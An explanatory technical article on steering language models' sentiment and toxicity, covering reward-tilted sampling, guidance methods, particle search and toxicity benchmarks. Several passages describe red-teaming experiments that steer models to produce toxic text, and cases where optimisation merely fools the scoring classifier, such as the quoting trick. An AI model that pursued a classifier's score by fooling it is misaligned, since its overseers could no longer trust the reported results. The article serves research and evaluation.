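# Measuring control of sentiment and toxicity in generated text: classifiers as reward and judge, their failures, and what the benchmarks show

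## What does it mean to control sentiment or toxicity, and how is success judged?

Controlled text generation means getting a language model to produce text that has a chosen attribute and still reads well. Researchers often test control methods on sentiment, which is the emotional tone of a text, and toxicity, which is roughly how rude or abusive it is.

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The product of these numbers is the probability of a whole text x with tokens x₁ to xₙ:

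p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model writes by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Diffusion language models, which many recent control experiments use, instead start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. Both kinds of model define a distribution over whole texts.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, define control as a move from p(x), the probability of a text, to p(x | C), its probability given a condition C such as "positive". Given the prompt "The soup arrived", the base model, with no control applied, might continue "cold, and nobody apologised". Control towards positive sentiment should make "steaming, and it smelled wonderful" more likely. For toxicity, if the prompt is "My neighbour has blocked my drive again", "so I left him a note" is a less toxic continuation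 than "because he is an idiot". In both examples the events change along with the tone, and sentiment control does not guarantee factual accuracy.

### Three tasks

The first task is to steer sentiment towards a target, usually in film reviews. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, up to 64 tokens of an IMDB review and trained it to write a positive continuation of 48 tokens. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) kept the goal but used 600 openings of only two to eight words each. The target could equally be negative or neutral. Liang and colleagues point out that no absolute standard makes positive output better than neutral output.

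Detoxification, or lowering toxicity, starts from text that is abusive or likely to become so. *CausalDetox* (2026) measured how much the toxicity score fell from the input sentence to the model's output. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) scored ten-token continuations of prompts from collections such as RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings.

Other researchers raise toxicity on purpose. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) present this as red-teaming, the search for a system's harmful behaviour before deployment. It is also a hard test of a search method, because toxic samples are rare. One of their base models, a small diffusion model called MDLM, wrote toxic text in 0.3% of samples. In *Value-Informed Schedule Trimming for Accelerated Sequential Monte Carlo Guidance in Discrete Diffusion*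 (2026), the base rate was 0.8%.

A method's success at raising toxicity is not evidence that it would make a model safer. It can raise toxicity by finding some of the texts that a classifier flags, but to lower toxicity it has to keep such texts out of everything the model writes, including replies to prompts that invite abuse. The classifier's mistakes also affect the two results differently. Wrongly flagging harmless text makes a method look better at raising toxicity, while missing abuse makes it look better at lowering it. Tests of lowering toxicity also need different prompts, because a base rate of 0.3% leaves almost no toxic text to remove.

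Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion through Iterative Refinement*, ran one experiment to raise toxicity and another to lower it. To raise it, they used 15 prompts from earlier work on controlled generation and rewarded the classifier's probability of "toxic". To lower it, they rewarded the probability of "non-toxic" and generated 20 continuations for each of the 15 prompts with the highest toxicity scores in RealToxicityPrompts. With at least four times the base compute, fewer than 10% of the continuations were flagged as toxic. The method tended to achieve this by completing the sentence as though it were quoting someone else. Readers may not consider such text detoxified, and an experiment in raising toxicity would not have revealed this tendency.

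### The reward-tilted distribution

All of these tasks fit one formula. Let r(x) be the reward, the score that a control method tries to raise; here it comes from an attribute classifier, a model that reads a text and returns a number for, say, positive sentiment. Many methods then aim at the reward-tilted distribution:

p\*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ r(x))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the sum Z over all possible texts makes the probabilities add up to one. The number λ sets the strength of control. At λ = 0 the base model is unchanged, and as λ grows the reward counts for more relative to the base model's probabilities.

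An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the prompt is "The film was", only three continuations are possible, and the reward is the classifier's probability of positive sentiment.

| Continuation | p(x) | r(x) | p\*(x) at λ = 2 | p\*(x) at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two hours long." | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| "dull from start to finish." | 0.30 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| "a delight." | 0.10 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

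At λ = 2 the weights are 0.60 · e¹ ≈ 1.63, 0.30 · e⁰ = 0.30 and 0.10 · e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 2.67, gives the fourth column. The bland sentence is still the most likely because the base model gave it such a high probability. Most of the probability gained by the praise came from the complaint. At λ = 10 the model would generate "a delight" almost every time.

The usual measure of how far control has moved the model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, it is the average, over texts from the controlled model q, of the logarithm of how much more probable q makes each text than the base model p does:

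D(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. In the example, it is about 0.18 at λ = 2 and 2.07 at λ = 10, in natural logarithms. It can approach but never exceed log 10 ≈ 2.30, the value for a model that always writes "a delight".

The exponential form may look arbitrary. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain where it comes from. Suppose that one wants a high average reward but charges a price β for each unit of KL divergence. For any candidate distribution q, a rearrangement of terms gives

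average reward under q − β · D(q ‖ p) = β log Z − β · D(q ‖ p\*)

where p\* is the reward-tilted distribution with λ = 1/β. The term β log Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice of q is p\* itself. Without the price, the best choice is a model that puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse has nothing to do with a faulty reward. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that could write only one sentence.

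Notation varies enough to mislead. Singhal and colleagues multiply the reward by λ, as above, while *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) divides by a quantity with the same name, so that a large λ there means weak control. The scale of the reward matters as well. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) set λ = 10 and used the logarithm of the classifier's probability as reward, which amounts to raising that probability to the tenth power. A text that the classifier rates 0.9 then gains a factor of about 357 over a text that it rates 0.5. With the plain probability as reward and the same λ, the factor is about 55. (With the logarithm and λ = 1, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule, and p\* is exactly the p(x | C) of the definition, provided one trusts the classifier.)

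The target p\* is easy to write down but hard to compute. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ texts of fifty tokens, so no one can compute Z by summing over them, and control methods have to approximate p\* by training or sampling. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between methods that fail because they approximate the target badly and those that fail because the reward defining the target doesn't capture what people wanted. A higher reward is evidence only about how well a method approximates the target.

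### The classifier as filter, reward and judge

Researchers can use an attribute classifier at three points in an experiment. Before training, it can act as a filter, with developers removing the text it flags from the training data. During training or generation, it can supply the reward, in which case it is the guiding classifier. Afterwards, it can be the judge, and the researchers report its judgments as the result. People and general-purpose language models can also be judges.

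*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) documents how one tool came to fill several of these roles. They found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of those papers and to evaluate language models in 61. It also supplied training labels for some control methods that it was later used to evaluate. Hartmann and colleagues object that if the filter and the judge share an error, neither step reveals it, because the judge cannot detect what the filter wrongly removed.

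Evaluating with a held-out classifier, one not used for steering, is a partial remedy because the two classifiers may share blind spots. Singhal and colleagues steered with one toxicity classifier and reported results from that classifier and a second one. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) did the same.

### Attribute score, fluency and diversity

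If the attribute score were the only measure, a model could do well by endlessly repeating the same insult or the word "wonderful". Researchers therefore usually also report fluency, which is whether the text reads as competent language, and diversity, which is whether the model produces different texts or keeps repeating itself.

The common stand-in for fluency is perplexity. A scoring language model reads the text and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it; perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

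PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If the scoring model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which researchers take to be more fluent.

These three papers apply the formula in different ways, so their numbers are not comparable. Singhal and colleagues scored the generated text with a separate model, GPT2-XL. *CausalDetox* scored the text with the same model that wrote it, and also had GPT-4o-mini rate it from 0 (gibberish) to 2 (fluent). *Projecting Out the Malice* ran the detoxified model on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, so its perplexity measures damage to the model's general ability, not the fluency of the continuations.

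For diversity the usual measure is distinct-n, the number of different n-token sequences divided by the number of all n-token sequences:

distinct-n = (unique n-grams) / (all n-grams)

If each word is a token, "the film was good the film was good" has eight tokens, four of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.5. It has seven word pairs, four of them different, so distinct-2 is about 0.57. *Value-Informed Schedule Trimming* instead includes diversity in the attribute score by reporting the share of samples that are both toxic and unique. It treats two texts as identical when their normalised edit distance is at most 5%. The uniqueness requirement matters for samplers that copy promising drafts, since they can end up with eight versions of one text.

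A result from Singhal and colleagues shows why control, fluency and diversity should be measured together. With their strongest setting on MDLM, the share of texts that the held-out classifier labelled toxic rose from 1.9% to 51.7%. Perplexity hardly changed, from 85.3 to 82.9, and distinct-1, -2 and -3 went from 57%, 91% and 94% to 57%, 89% and 92%. By these measures, control had little effect on fluency or diversity. But the text was not fluent to start with, as GPT-2 Medium, an ordinary model that writes one token after another, scored 14.1 on the same perplexity measure.

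### Why these two attributes

Researchers test control methods on sentiment and toxicity largely because both are quick and cheap to measure. A classifier scores a text in a fraction of a second, whereas human readers take longer and must be paid. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) needed a language model to judge its dialogue and summarisation tests, but for positive film reviews it treated a released sentiment classifier as the ground truth. It could then plot reward against KL divergence to see which training method gained more reward with less divergence. The attributes are also easy to understand. Anyone can judge whether a sample review is positive, which is not true of, say, whether a designed protein works.

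A released classifier also lets other groups rerun the test. Singhal and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, the nested Monte Carlo paper, and Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, all use the toxicity classifier that Logacheva and colleagues published in 2022 as a reward. Such shared tests are becoming less useful, since Dang and colleagues found their control tasks, including sentiment and toxicity, already near saturation, with accuracy often close to 100%. A rerun also requires the classifier to remain available and unchanged. Anyone can keep a copy of a downloadable model, but Perspective API runs on Jigsaw's servers. Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers and, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, will keep the service active only until 31 December 2026.

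## How do control methods steer a model's text?

The reward-tilted distribution p\* gives probabilities for finished texts, but a language model has to commit to each token while the rest of the text does not yet exist. Let s be an unfinished text, and let W(s) be the average of exp(λ r(x)) over all the ways in which the base model might complete it. Under p\*, the texts that begin with s have a total probability of p(s) · W(s) / Z. Dividing this quantity for "s followed by token v" by the same quantity for s gives an exact rule for the next token:

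p\*(v | s) = p(v | s) · W(s + v) / W(s)

In words, a token's probability under p\* is its probability under the base model multiplied by the factor by which the token changes W. If we could compute W, we could sample from p\* token by token, without search or training. But W averages over too many completions to compute, and control methods differ mainly in how they estimate it or avoid needing it.

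### Guidance at each token

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, estimate W with a small classifier. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text has attribute a, and λ = 1, then W(s + v) is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, and the rule turns into Bayes' rule:

p(v | s, a) ∝ p(v | s) · p(a | s + v)

An ordinary sentiment classifier is a poor source for the second factor, because it learned from whole texts and can predict very little from an opening such as "The soup". Yang and Klein therefore train the classifier on every opening of each labelled text, from the first token onward, and give each opening the label of the whole text. The classifier thus learns to predict the sentiment of a text before it is finished. At each step it scores the 200 tokens that the base model ranks highest. The method multiplies each token's probability under the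 base model by the classifier's probability, rescales the products to add up to one and draws a token. A text of fifty tokens needs 10,000 classifier evaluations, which is practical only because the classifier is much smaller than the base model.

When Yang and Klein steered text towards the topic of space, forecasting led the method to produce the phrase "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on its list of space words, but the phrase leads easily to "Earth". The forecasts can be wrong, however, because W averages over the base model's completions, while a classifier trained on reviews learns how reviewers complete their sentences. If reviewers usually follow "The acting is fine" with "but" and the base model seldom does, the forecast will be too negative.

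*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) computes the same factor with a small language model, fine-tuned on texts that each begin with a label such as "positive" or "negative". During generation, the model runs twice per token, once with each label. Each run gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so Bayes' rule yields p(a | s + v) for every possible next token at once, where an ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each. If the earlier tokens fit both labels equally well, the result is p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻), where p⁺ and p⁻ are the token's probabilities under the two labels. Comparing the labels also cancels out effects they share. For example, a model tuned on film reviews makes "cinematic" more likely under both labels, so this doesn't raise the word's classification probability. To strengthen control, *GeDi* raises the classification probability to a power ω greater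 than one and discards tokens for which that probability is low.

In DExperts the classification step disappears. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, tune one small model, the expert, on text with the desired attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with the undesired one. Each model produces logits, the raw scores that a function called softmax turns into probabilities. With z for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, the next token comes from

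softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the resulting probability is proportional to p(v | s) · (p⁺ / p⁻)^α. The attribute information comes from the labels used to sort the training text, so no attribute classifier is needed during generation.

The table shows one step with invented numbers. The text so far is "The service was", only three next tokens are possible, and the target is positive sentiment. The example gives GeDi and DExperts the same pair of small models and omits GeDi's correction for text length.

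| Next token | Base model | p(positive) from FUDGE's classifier | FUDGE | p⁺ and p⁻ | GeDi, ω = 2 | DExperts, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slow" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "fine" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| "superb" | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

For "superb", FUDGE multiplies 0.20 by 0.95 to get 0.19, then divides by 0.42, the sum of the three products, to get a final probability of 0.45. GeDi computes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 and squares it. DExperts multiplies 0.20 by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. All three methods cut "slow" to about 0.12, but they differ in how much they favor "superb" over "fine". FUDGE and GeDi weight each token by a probability, which cannot exceed one, while DExperts uses a ratio with no upper limit. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the anti-expert gives it 0.0001, DExperts multiplies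 the token's weight by 100, even though the token is unlikely under both models.

PPLM is older than these methods and intervenes deeper in the model. A transformer, the standard design for language models, stores keys and values for the tokens it has already processed, and later tokens depend on earlier ones only through this store. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steers text by changing the stored numbers. It estimates the probability of the desired attribute with an attribute model, which can be a list of topic words or a single layer that reads the language model's hidden states. At each token, the method runs the model forward, computes how small changes to the stored numbers would affect that probability, and moves them in the direction that raises it. After three to ten such steps, it runs the model again and draws a token from the new probabilities.

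Dathathri and colleagues warn that the procedure alone soon produces unrealistic text that merely fools the classifier, so they add two constraints. A KL term keeps the altered predictions close to the original ones during the updates. Before sampling, they also combine the altered distribution p̃ with the original distribution p, in proportion to p̃^γ · p^(1−γ), with γ between 0.8 and 0.95. A token with zero probability under the base model therefore keeps zero probability. They can also generate several texts, discard the repetitive ones and keep the one that the attribute model scores highest.

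Repeated backward passes make PPLM slow. Krause and colleagues timed the generation of 256-token texts with GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. The plain model took 0.060 seconds per token, GeDi 0.095 and PPLM 3.116. A whole text therefore took about 15 seconds with the plain model, 24 seconds with GeDi and 13 minutes with PPLM.

### Activation steering and prompting

Activation steering also changes hidden states, but usually without computing gradients while the model generates text. In its simplest form, researchers run the model on positive and negative texts, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of the resulting vector at that layer for every token. This method uses a classifier only if researchers sorted the examples with one, and it adds negligible computation per text. Its weakness is that it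 applies the same vector at the same strength whether or not the text needs it. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes RE-Control, which instead chooses a new vector for each token. RE-Control trains a value function to predict the final reward from the last hidden layer, then uses that function's gradient to choose each vector. Training the value function requires many scored responses, and the paper reports that RE-Control used 349,000 prompts to collect them.

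Prompting adds even less computation, because the model only has to process the extra tokens in the prompt. The user writes "Continue this review in a positive tone", or puts a few positive reviews before the one to continue. Prompting doesn't use a classifier, except perhaps to choose among prompts or judge the output. It works best on models trained to follow instructions. GPT-2 and MDLM, the base models in many control experiments, had no such training and may continue the request as ordinary text instead of following it. A prompt also has no numerical setting like λ, since "very positive" and "extremely positive" have no fixed strengths.

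### Training the model

Training moves the expense to the front. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the model writes a batch of texts, the classifier scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the model so that texts with above-average scores become more likely. A frozen copy of the base model supplies the penalty. For a text x from the current model q, the quantity to raise is

r(x) − β · log( q(x) / p(x) )

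Averaged over texts, this is the mean reward minus β times the KL divergence, so the best possible q is the reward-tilted distribution with λ = 1/β, as Korbak and colleagues showed. Training stores the effect of W in the model's weights, at least approximately, so generating a new text takes no more computation than with the base model. However, training requires thousands of scored texts, and each new reward or strength requires a separate run.

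A single score for a whole text gives every word the same credit, so "cold" and "lovely" are treated alike in "The food was cold but the staff were lovely". Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, instead reward each token by the change it causes in the classifier's probability. If "cold" takes the probability from 0.5 to 0.2 and "lovely" takes it from 0.3 to 0.9, the changes are −0.3 and +0.6, which a squashing function maps to 0.43 and 0.65. Before squashing, the changes along a text add up to its final probability minus the initial one, so the overall goal stays the same and only the division of credit changes. Li and colleagues worried that the model would also learn the classifier's quirks, so they sort the rewards into intervals and add noise within each one, which scrambles small differences between rewards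 but keeps large ones.

*Quark* (2022) replaces the reinforcement-learning update with ordinary language-model training. The current model writes texts, the classifier scores them, and the algorithm sorts them into groups from lowest to highest reward. Each group has its own special token, which the algorithm puts in front of the text. The model then trains to predict the text given this token, again with a KL penalty that keeps it near the original. In each new round, the model writes with the top group's token in front, so the new texts tend to score higher. Training on the low-scoring texts also teaches the model what the low-reward tokens mean. After training, generation needs no classifier and adds only one token to the input. *Quark* uses the scores only for sorting, so a probability and its logarithm work equally well as the reward.

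### Choosing among finished texts

Best-of-n requires no training and no access to the model's internals. For each output, the base model writes n texts, the classifier scores them all, and the method returns the one with the highest score. Like *Quark*, best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards.

The KL divergence that best-of-n can cause has a simple limit. Rank all the texts that the base model could write by reward, and let u be the share that rank below a given text. That text wins if the other n − 1 draws all fall below it, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could have produced it. Best-of-n therefore makes it n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. For the largest of n random numbers between zero and one, ln u averages −1/n, so the result is

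D(best-of-n ‖ base) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

with equality when no two texts tie and each is individually rare. The limit is 0.64 nats (units of natural logarithm) at n = 4, 1.20 at n = 8 and only 3.17 at n = 64.

Because best-of-n sampling diverges little from the base model, it has limited ability to produce texts that the base model rarely writes. With n = 8, it can make no text more than eight times as probable as it is under the base model. If 0.3% of the base model's texts are toxic, eight draws have a 2.4% chance of including a toxic one, and an even chance takes 231 draws. Kanai and colleagues cite a proof that best-of-n asymptotically optimises the same objective as KL-penalised training, but best-of-n is still inefficient when the target is rare.

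The inefficiency arises partly because each text is drawn independently of the others. AISP, a method by Kanai and colleagues, adds random vectors to the last hidden layer while the model writes n texts. It then averages the vectors, giving more weight to those that led to high rewards, and centres the next batch of random vectors on this average. After several rounds, it returns the best text found. The method generates n texts in each round and needs no trained value function.

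### Choosing among unfinished texts

A particle method saves computation by scoring texts before they are complete. Masked diffusion models provide a convenient score for these partial texts.

These models are trained on text in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced with a mask symbol, and they learn to predict the original tokens. To generate text, the model starts with every position masked. At each step it predicts a distribution over tokens for every masked position, and the sampler fills in some of those positions. If the schedule requires 50% of the tokens to be visible now and 60% after the next step, each masked position has a 0.1 / 0.5 = 20% chance of being filled. In the standard version, a token never changes after it is filled in.

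The same prediction can fill all the remaining gaps at once, producing a rough draft that an ordinary classifier can score. The draft is often clumsy because the sampler fills each gap independently. For example, "He flew to" followed by two gaps might become "He flew to New Angeles". The draft improves as fewer gaps remain.

Singhal and colleagues turn this into a loop that they call Feynman–Kac steering. It starts with k fully masked texts, the particles, and repeats three operations:

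1. Propose: each particle takes a step of ordinary unmasking with the base model.
2. Score: the sampler drafts the finished text for each particle, and the classifier scores the draft.
3. Resample: the sampler draws k particles from the current k, with replacement, and favours those with high weights.

In one version, the weight is exp(λ · gain), where the gain is the rise in estimated reward since the last check. Suppose λ = 5 and four particles gain 0, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. Their weights are 1, 1.65, 4.48 and 0.61, so resampling produces an average of 2.3 copies of the third particle and 0.3 of the last. Over a whole run, each particle's gains add up to its final reward minus the starting estimate. All particles share the same starting estimate, so the product of each particle's weights is proportional to exp(λ r(x)), as p\* requires. Poor drafts along the way make the search less efficient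 but don't change its target, and with enough particles the sample converges to p\*.

Other weights are possible if they have the right product. If the reward has a maximum, a particle that reaches it early can't improve further, and resampling may favor particles that improve later, so Singhal and colleagues also tried weights that depend on the highest reward so far. To steady the estimates, they draft several completions per particle and average exp(r) over them, or train a separate network to score the unfinished text. They resample only at intervals, every 20 steps for MDLM, to give the copies time to diverge. MDLM takes 1,000 steps, so eight particles require 8,000 passes through the generator, and 50 checks with 16 drafts per particle add 6,400 classifier evaluations. In their text experiments they returned only the highest-scoring particle at the end, so the reported text also reflects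 best-of-k selection and is not a plain draw from p\*.

In basic Feynman–Kac steering, the reward acts only after the base model has taken a step. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* lets each particle try M next steps instead of one. The sampler scores all M, picks one at random, favouring higher scores, and uses the average score as the particle's weight. This average is a better guide to the particle's prospects than the score of a single step, which may be high or low by chance. In the "fully adapted" variant, the sampler calculates these averages before it decides which particles to copy. If it then picks one particle three times, the copies can continue with three different candidates, whereas in the basic version they start from identical texts.

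In this paper, the score used to weight each particle is the ratio of the estimated W after the step to the estimated W before it. An earlier tutorial used only the numerator, which rewards a particle again at every step for the same promise and does not converge to p\* even with infinitely many particles.

The M candidates all come from one prediction, so the paper counts one generator pass per particle and step, as for the basic method. But the inner candidates add classifier evaluations. With eight particles, eight candidates each and four drafts per candidate, the algorithm as written requires 256 evaluations per step, compared with 32 without the inner candidates. The two methods use the same amount of compute only if these evaluations are left out of the count.

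*Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* saves passes in another way. When a model takes 1,000 steps to write fifty tokens, most steps reveal nothing. TReASURe skips to the next step that would reveal a token, picks one masked position and creates a branch for each of the most likely tokens there. It fills each branch's remaining gaps with the most likely tokens, scores the resulting draft once and keeps the best branches. A parent text needs one generator pass however many branches it has. Because the search keeps the top branches instead of drawing them in proportion to a weight, it favors high rewards but isn't guaranteed to sample from p\*.

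### Revising what is already there

Resampling can discard a text with a bad early token but cannot repair it. In IterRef, Lee and colleagues add a way back. At chosen points during generation, the method masks some of the revealed tokens again, lets the model refill them, and compares the estimated reward of the new version x′ with that of the old one x. It accepts the change with probability

min( 1, exp( (r(x′) − r(x)) / α ) )

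where a small α means strong control. An improvement always passes. With α = 0.1, a fall in reward from 0.6 to 0.5 still has a 37% chance, which helps the search to leave texts that no single revision would improve. Lee and colleagues prove that, with exact rewards for unfinished texts and enough repetitions, the unfinished text ends up with the right distribution even if it started with the wrong one.

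The underlying algorithm, Multiple-Try Metropolis, draws N candidate revisions and then another N − 1 in the opposite direction to keep the acceptance test valid. For k revisions at each of T steps, this takes Tk(2N − 1) evaluations. Lee and colleagues choose the weights so that the formula doesn't need the backward candidates. They also reuse leftover candidates after a rejection and revise only at some of the steps. When they compare compute budgets, they count one run of the classifier the same as one pass of the generator.

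Dang and colleagues revise on a larger scale with particle Gibbs, which runs a complete particle search and picks one particle's whole history, from blank to finished text, as a reference. The next search includes this history as a particle that resampling cannot remove, and starts the other particles afresh. It then picks a new reference from all the particles, including the old reference. Each round takes as much compute as a full search, but the user can stop as soon as the reward passes a threshold, so easy prompts take less compute than hard ones.

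### Particles and learned values for left-to-right models

A model that writes from left to right has not yet produced the ending when a prefix needs to be scored. It could write several complete endings for every prefix and average their rewards, but with a hundred tokens still to come, that would take far more computation than generating the text itself. Singhal and colleagues describe two alternatives. Lew and colleagues (2023) used only rewards that they could compute within a fixed window ahead. Zhao and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), learn to estimate the average reward from the prefix.

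The "twist" is a trained estimate of W(s). Each particle is a prefix. The sampler extends it by a token, multiplies its weight by the ratio of the new twist to the old one, and resamples, much as in Feynman–Kac steering. If the proposals come from the base model, the twist affects only which prefixes survive. It can also shape the proposals by tilting the next-token probabilities, as FUDGE does. If the twist were perfect, tilted proposals would follow the exact rule for p\* and one particle would be enough. When it is imperfect, the sampler still weights finished texts by the actual reward, so enough particles can correct the errors. FUDGE has no such correction, so its forecasting errors carry over into the text.

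Controlled decoding uses a learned value for each prefix but no particles. In *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) train the value network on texts sampled from the frozen base model, with a reward model scoring each finished text. This avoids FUDGE's mismatch between the base model's endings and those in a labelled dataset, though they sample the training texts at a high temperature, which makes them more varied than normal output. During generation, they multiply a token's probability by V(s + v) / V(s), where V is the predicted reward, s is the prefix and v is the token. Dividing by V(s) would make no difference if they adjusted every token, because it would cancel, but they adjust only the ten most likely tokens, and the division keeps those ten on the same scale as the rest.

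Recent work often multiplies by exp(λV) instead. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines V as the probability that the response will be safe if the base model finishes it. The exponential rule resembles p\* but solves a different problem, one with a separate KL penalty for each token. With the classifier's p(positive) values from the earlier table (0.10, 0.60 and 0.95) as V and λ = 2, the exponential rule gives "slow", "fine" and "superb" probabilities of 0.21, 0.34 and 0.45. If the final reward is 1 for a positive text and 0 otherwise, the exact W is 1 + V · (e² − 1), which gives 0.22, 0.39 and 0.38. The exact rule gives "fine" a higher probability because it accounts for later steering, which can still make the text positive after an adequate start.

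Einbinder and colleagues object that any such tilt also changes responses that were already acceptable. Their alternative removes every token whose value falls below a threshold c and leaves the others in their original proportions. With c = 0.5, "slow" is removed, and "fine" and "superb" get probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same three-to-two ratio as in the base model. This method suits detoxification better than sentiment control, because detoxification aims to avoid one kind of text, while sentiment control should make even acceptable neutral sentences more positive.

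The threshold also guarantees a limit on unnecessary interference. If V is exact and the base model has a 95% chance of responding safely to each prompt, a threshold of 0.3 interferes with at most 2.3% of the responses that would have been safe anyway. Since a trained network only estimates V, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate collection of safe responses, so that the limit holds despite the network's errors.

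## How do the standard benchmarks turn generated text into scores?

A classifier scores one text at a time. Researchers combine these scores into one or two numbers for a whole controlled generation method, and they must choose the prompts, the number and length of the continuations, and the rule for combining the scores. These choices can change a result as much as the control method does.

### RealToxicityPrompts

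Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, built the usual test of detoxification, a set of about 100,000 English sentence openings. They started from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored its sentences with Perspective API. Because abuse is rare online, a random sample would have contained little of it. They therefore drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, from 0–0.25 up to 0.75–1. Then they split each sentence in the middle, kept the first half as the prompt and scored the two halves separately. (PolygloToxicityPrompts and RTP-LX extend this kind of test to other languages.)

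Half of the full sentences score 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the prompts do, because the abuse is usually in only one half of the sentence. By subtraction, more than a third of the 77,000 "non-toxic" prompts must come from toxic sentences. These prompts are riskier than harmless text picked at random.

To test a model, Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. They used nucleus sampling, which at each step draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Perspective API gave the continuations scores s₁ to s₂₅, and two metrics summarise them:

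expected maximum toxicity = average over prompts of max(s₁, …, s₂₅)

toxicity probability = share of prompts for which max(s₁, …, s₂₅) ≥ 0.5

GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.75 and 88% on toxic prompts. GPT-3, a far larger model, scored about the same on both sets of prompts.

Both metrics use only the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations. If one continuation scores 0.62 and the rest score 0.05, the prompt gets the same result as if all 25 had scored 0.62. The classifier also scores each continuation without the prompt. After a prompt that calls a group of people liars, "and their children are no better" may get a low score even though it extends the abuse.

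### How the protocol shapes the number

Suppose that each continuation has the same probability q of reaching the threshold, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n continuations reaches it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of continuations over the threshold | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 25 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 22% | 63% |
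| 3% | 14% | 26% | 53% | 95% |

A model that stays below the toxicity threshold 99% of the time will still produce at least one toxic text for 22% of prompts when it is sampled 25 times per prompt. The expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of samples. When Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 generate text without a prompt, the expected maximum was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100.

Toxicity probability also depends on how risk varies between prompts, and real prompts are not equally risky. If one prompt in a hundred always produces toxic text and the others never do, 1% of continuations are toxic and only 1% of prompts fail, however many samples the model generates. An average rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any toxicity probability between 1% and 22%. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 48% implies that at least 2.6% of its continuations were toxic, but the share could be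 higher.

PPLM, which nudges a model's stored keys and values, shows how such details can affect a ranking. Gehman and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 17% for it on non-toxic prompts, the lowest of the detoxification methods they tested, followed by 23% for further training on the least toxic web pages. But PPLM was so slow that they drew only 10 continuations per prompt. With 25, its toxicity probability in the same setup could have been as high as 37%, so the order of the two methods is uncertain. They also ran PPLM on a larger GPT-2 than they used for the other methods and restricted it to the ten most likely tokens at each step.

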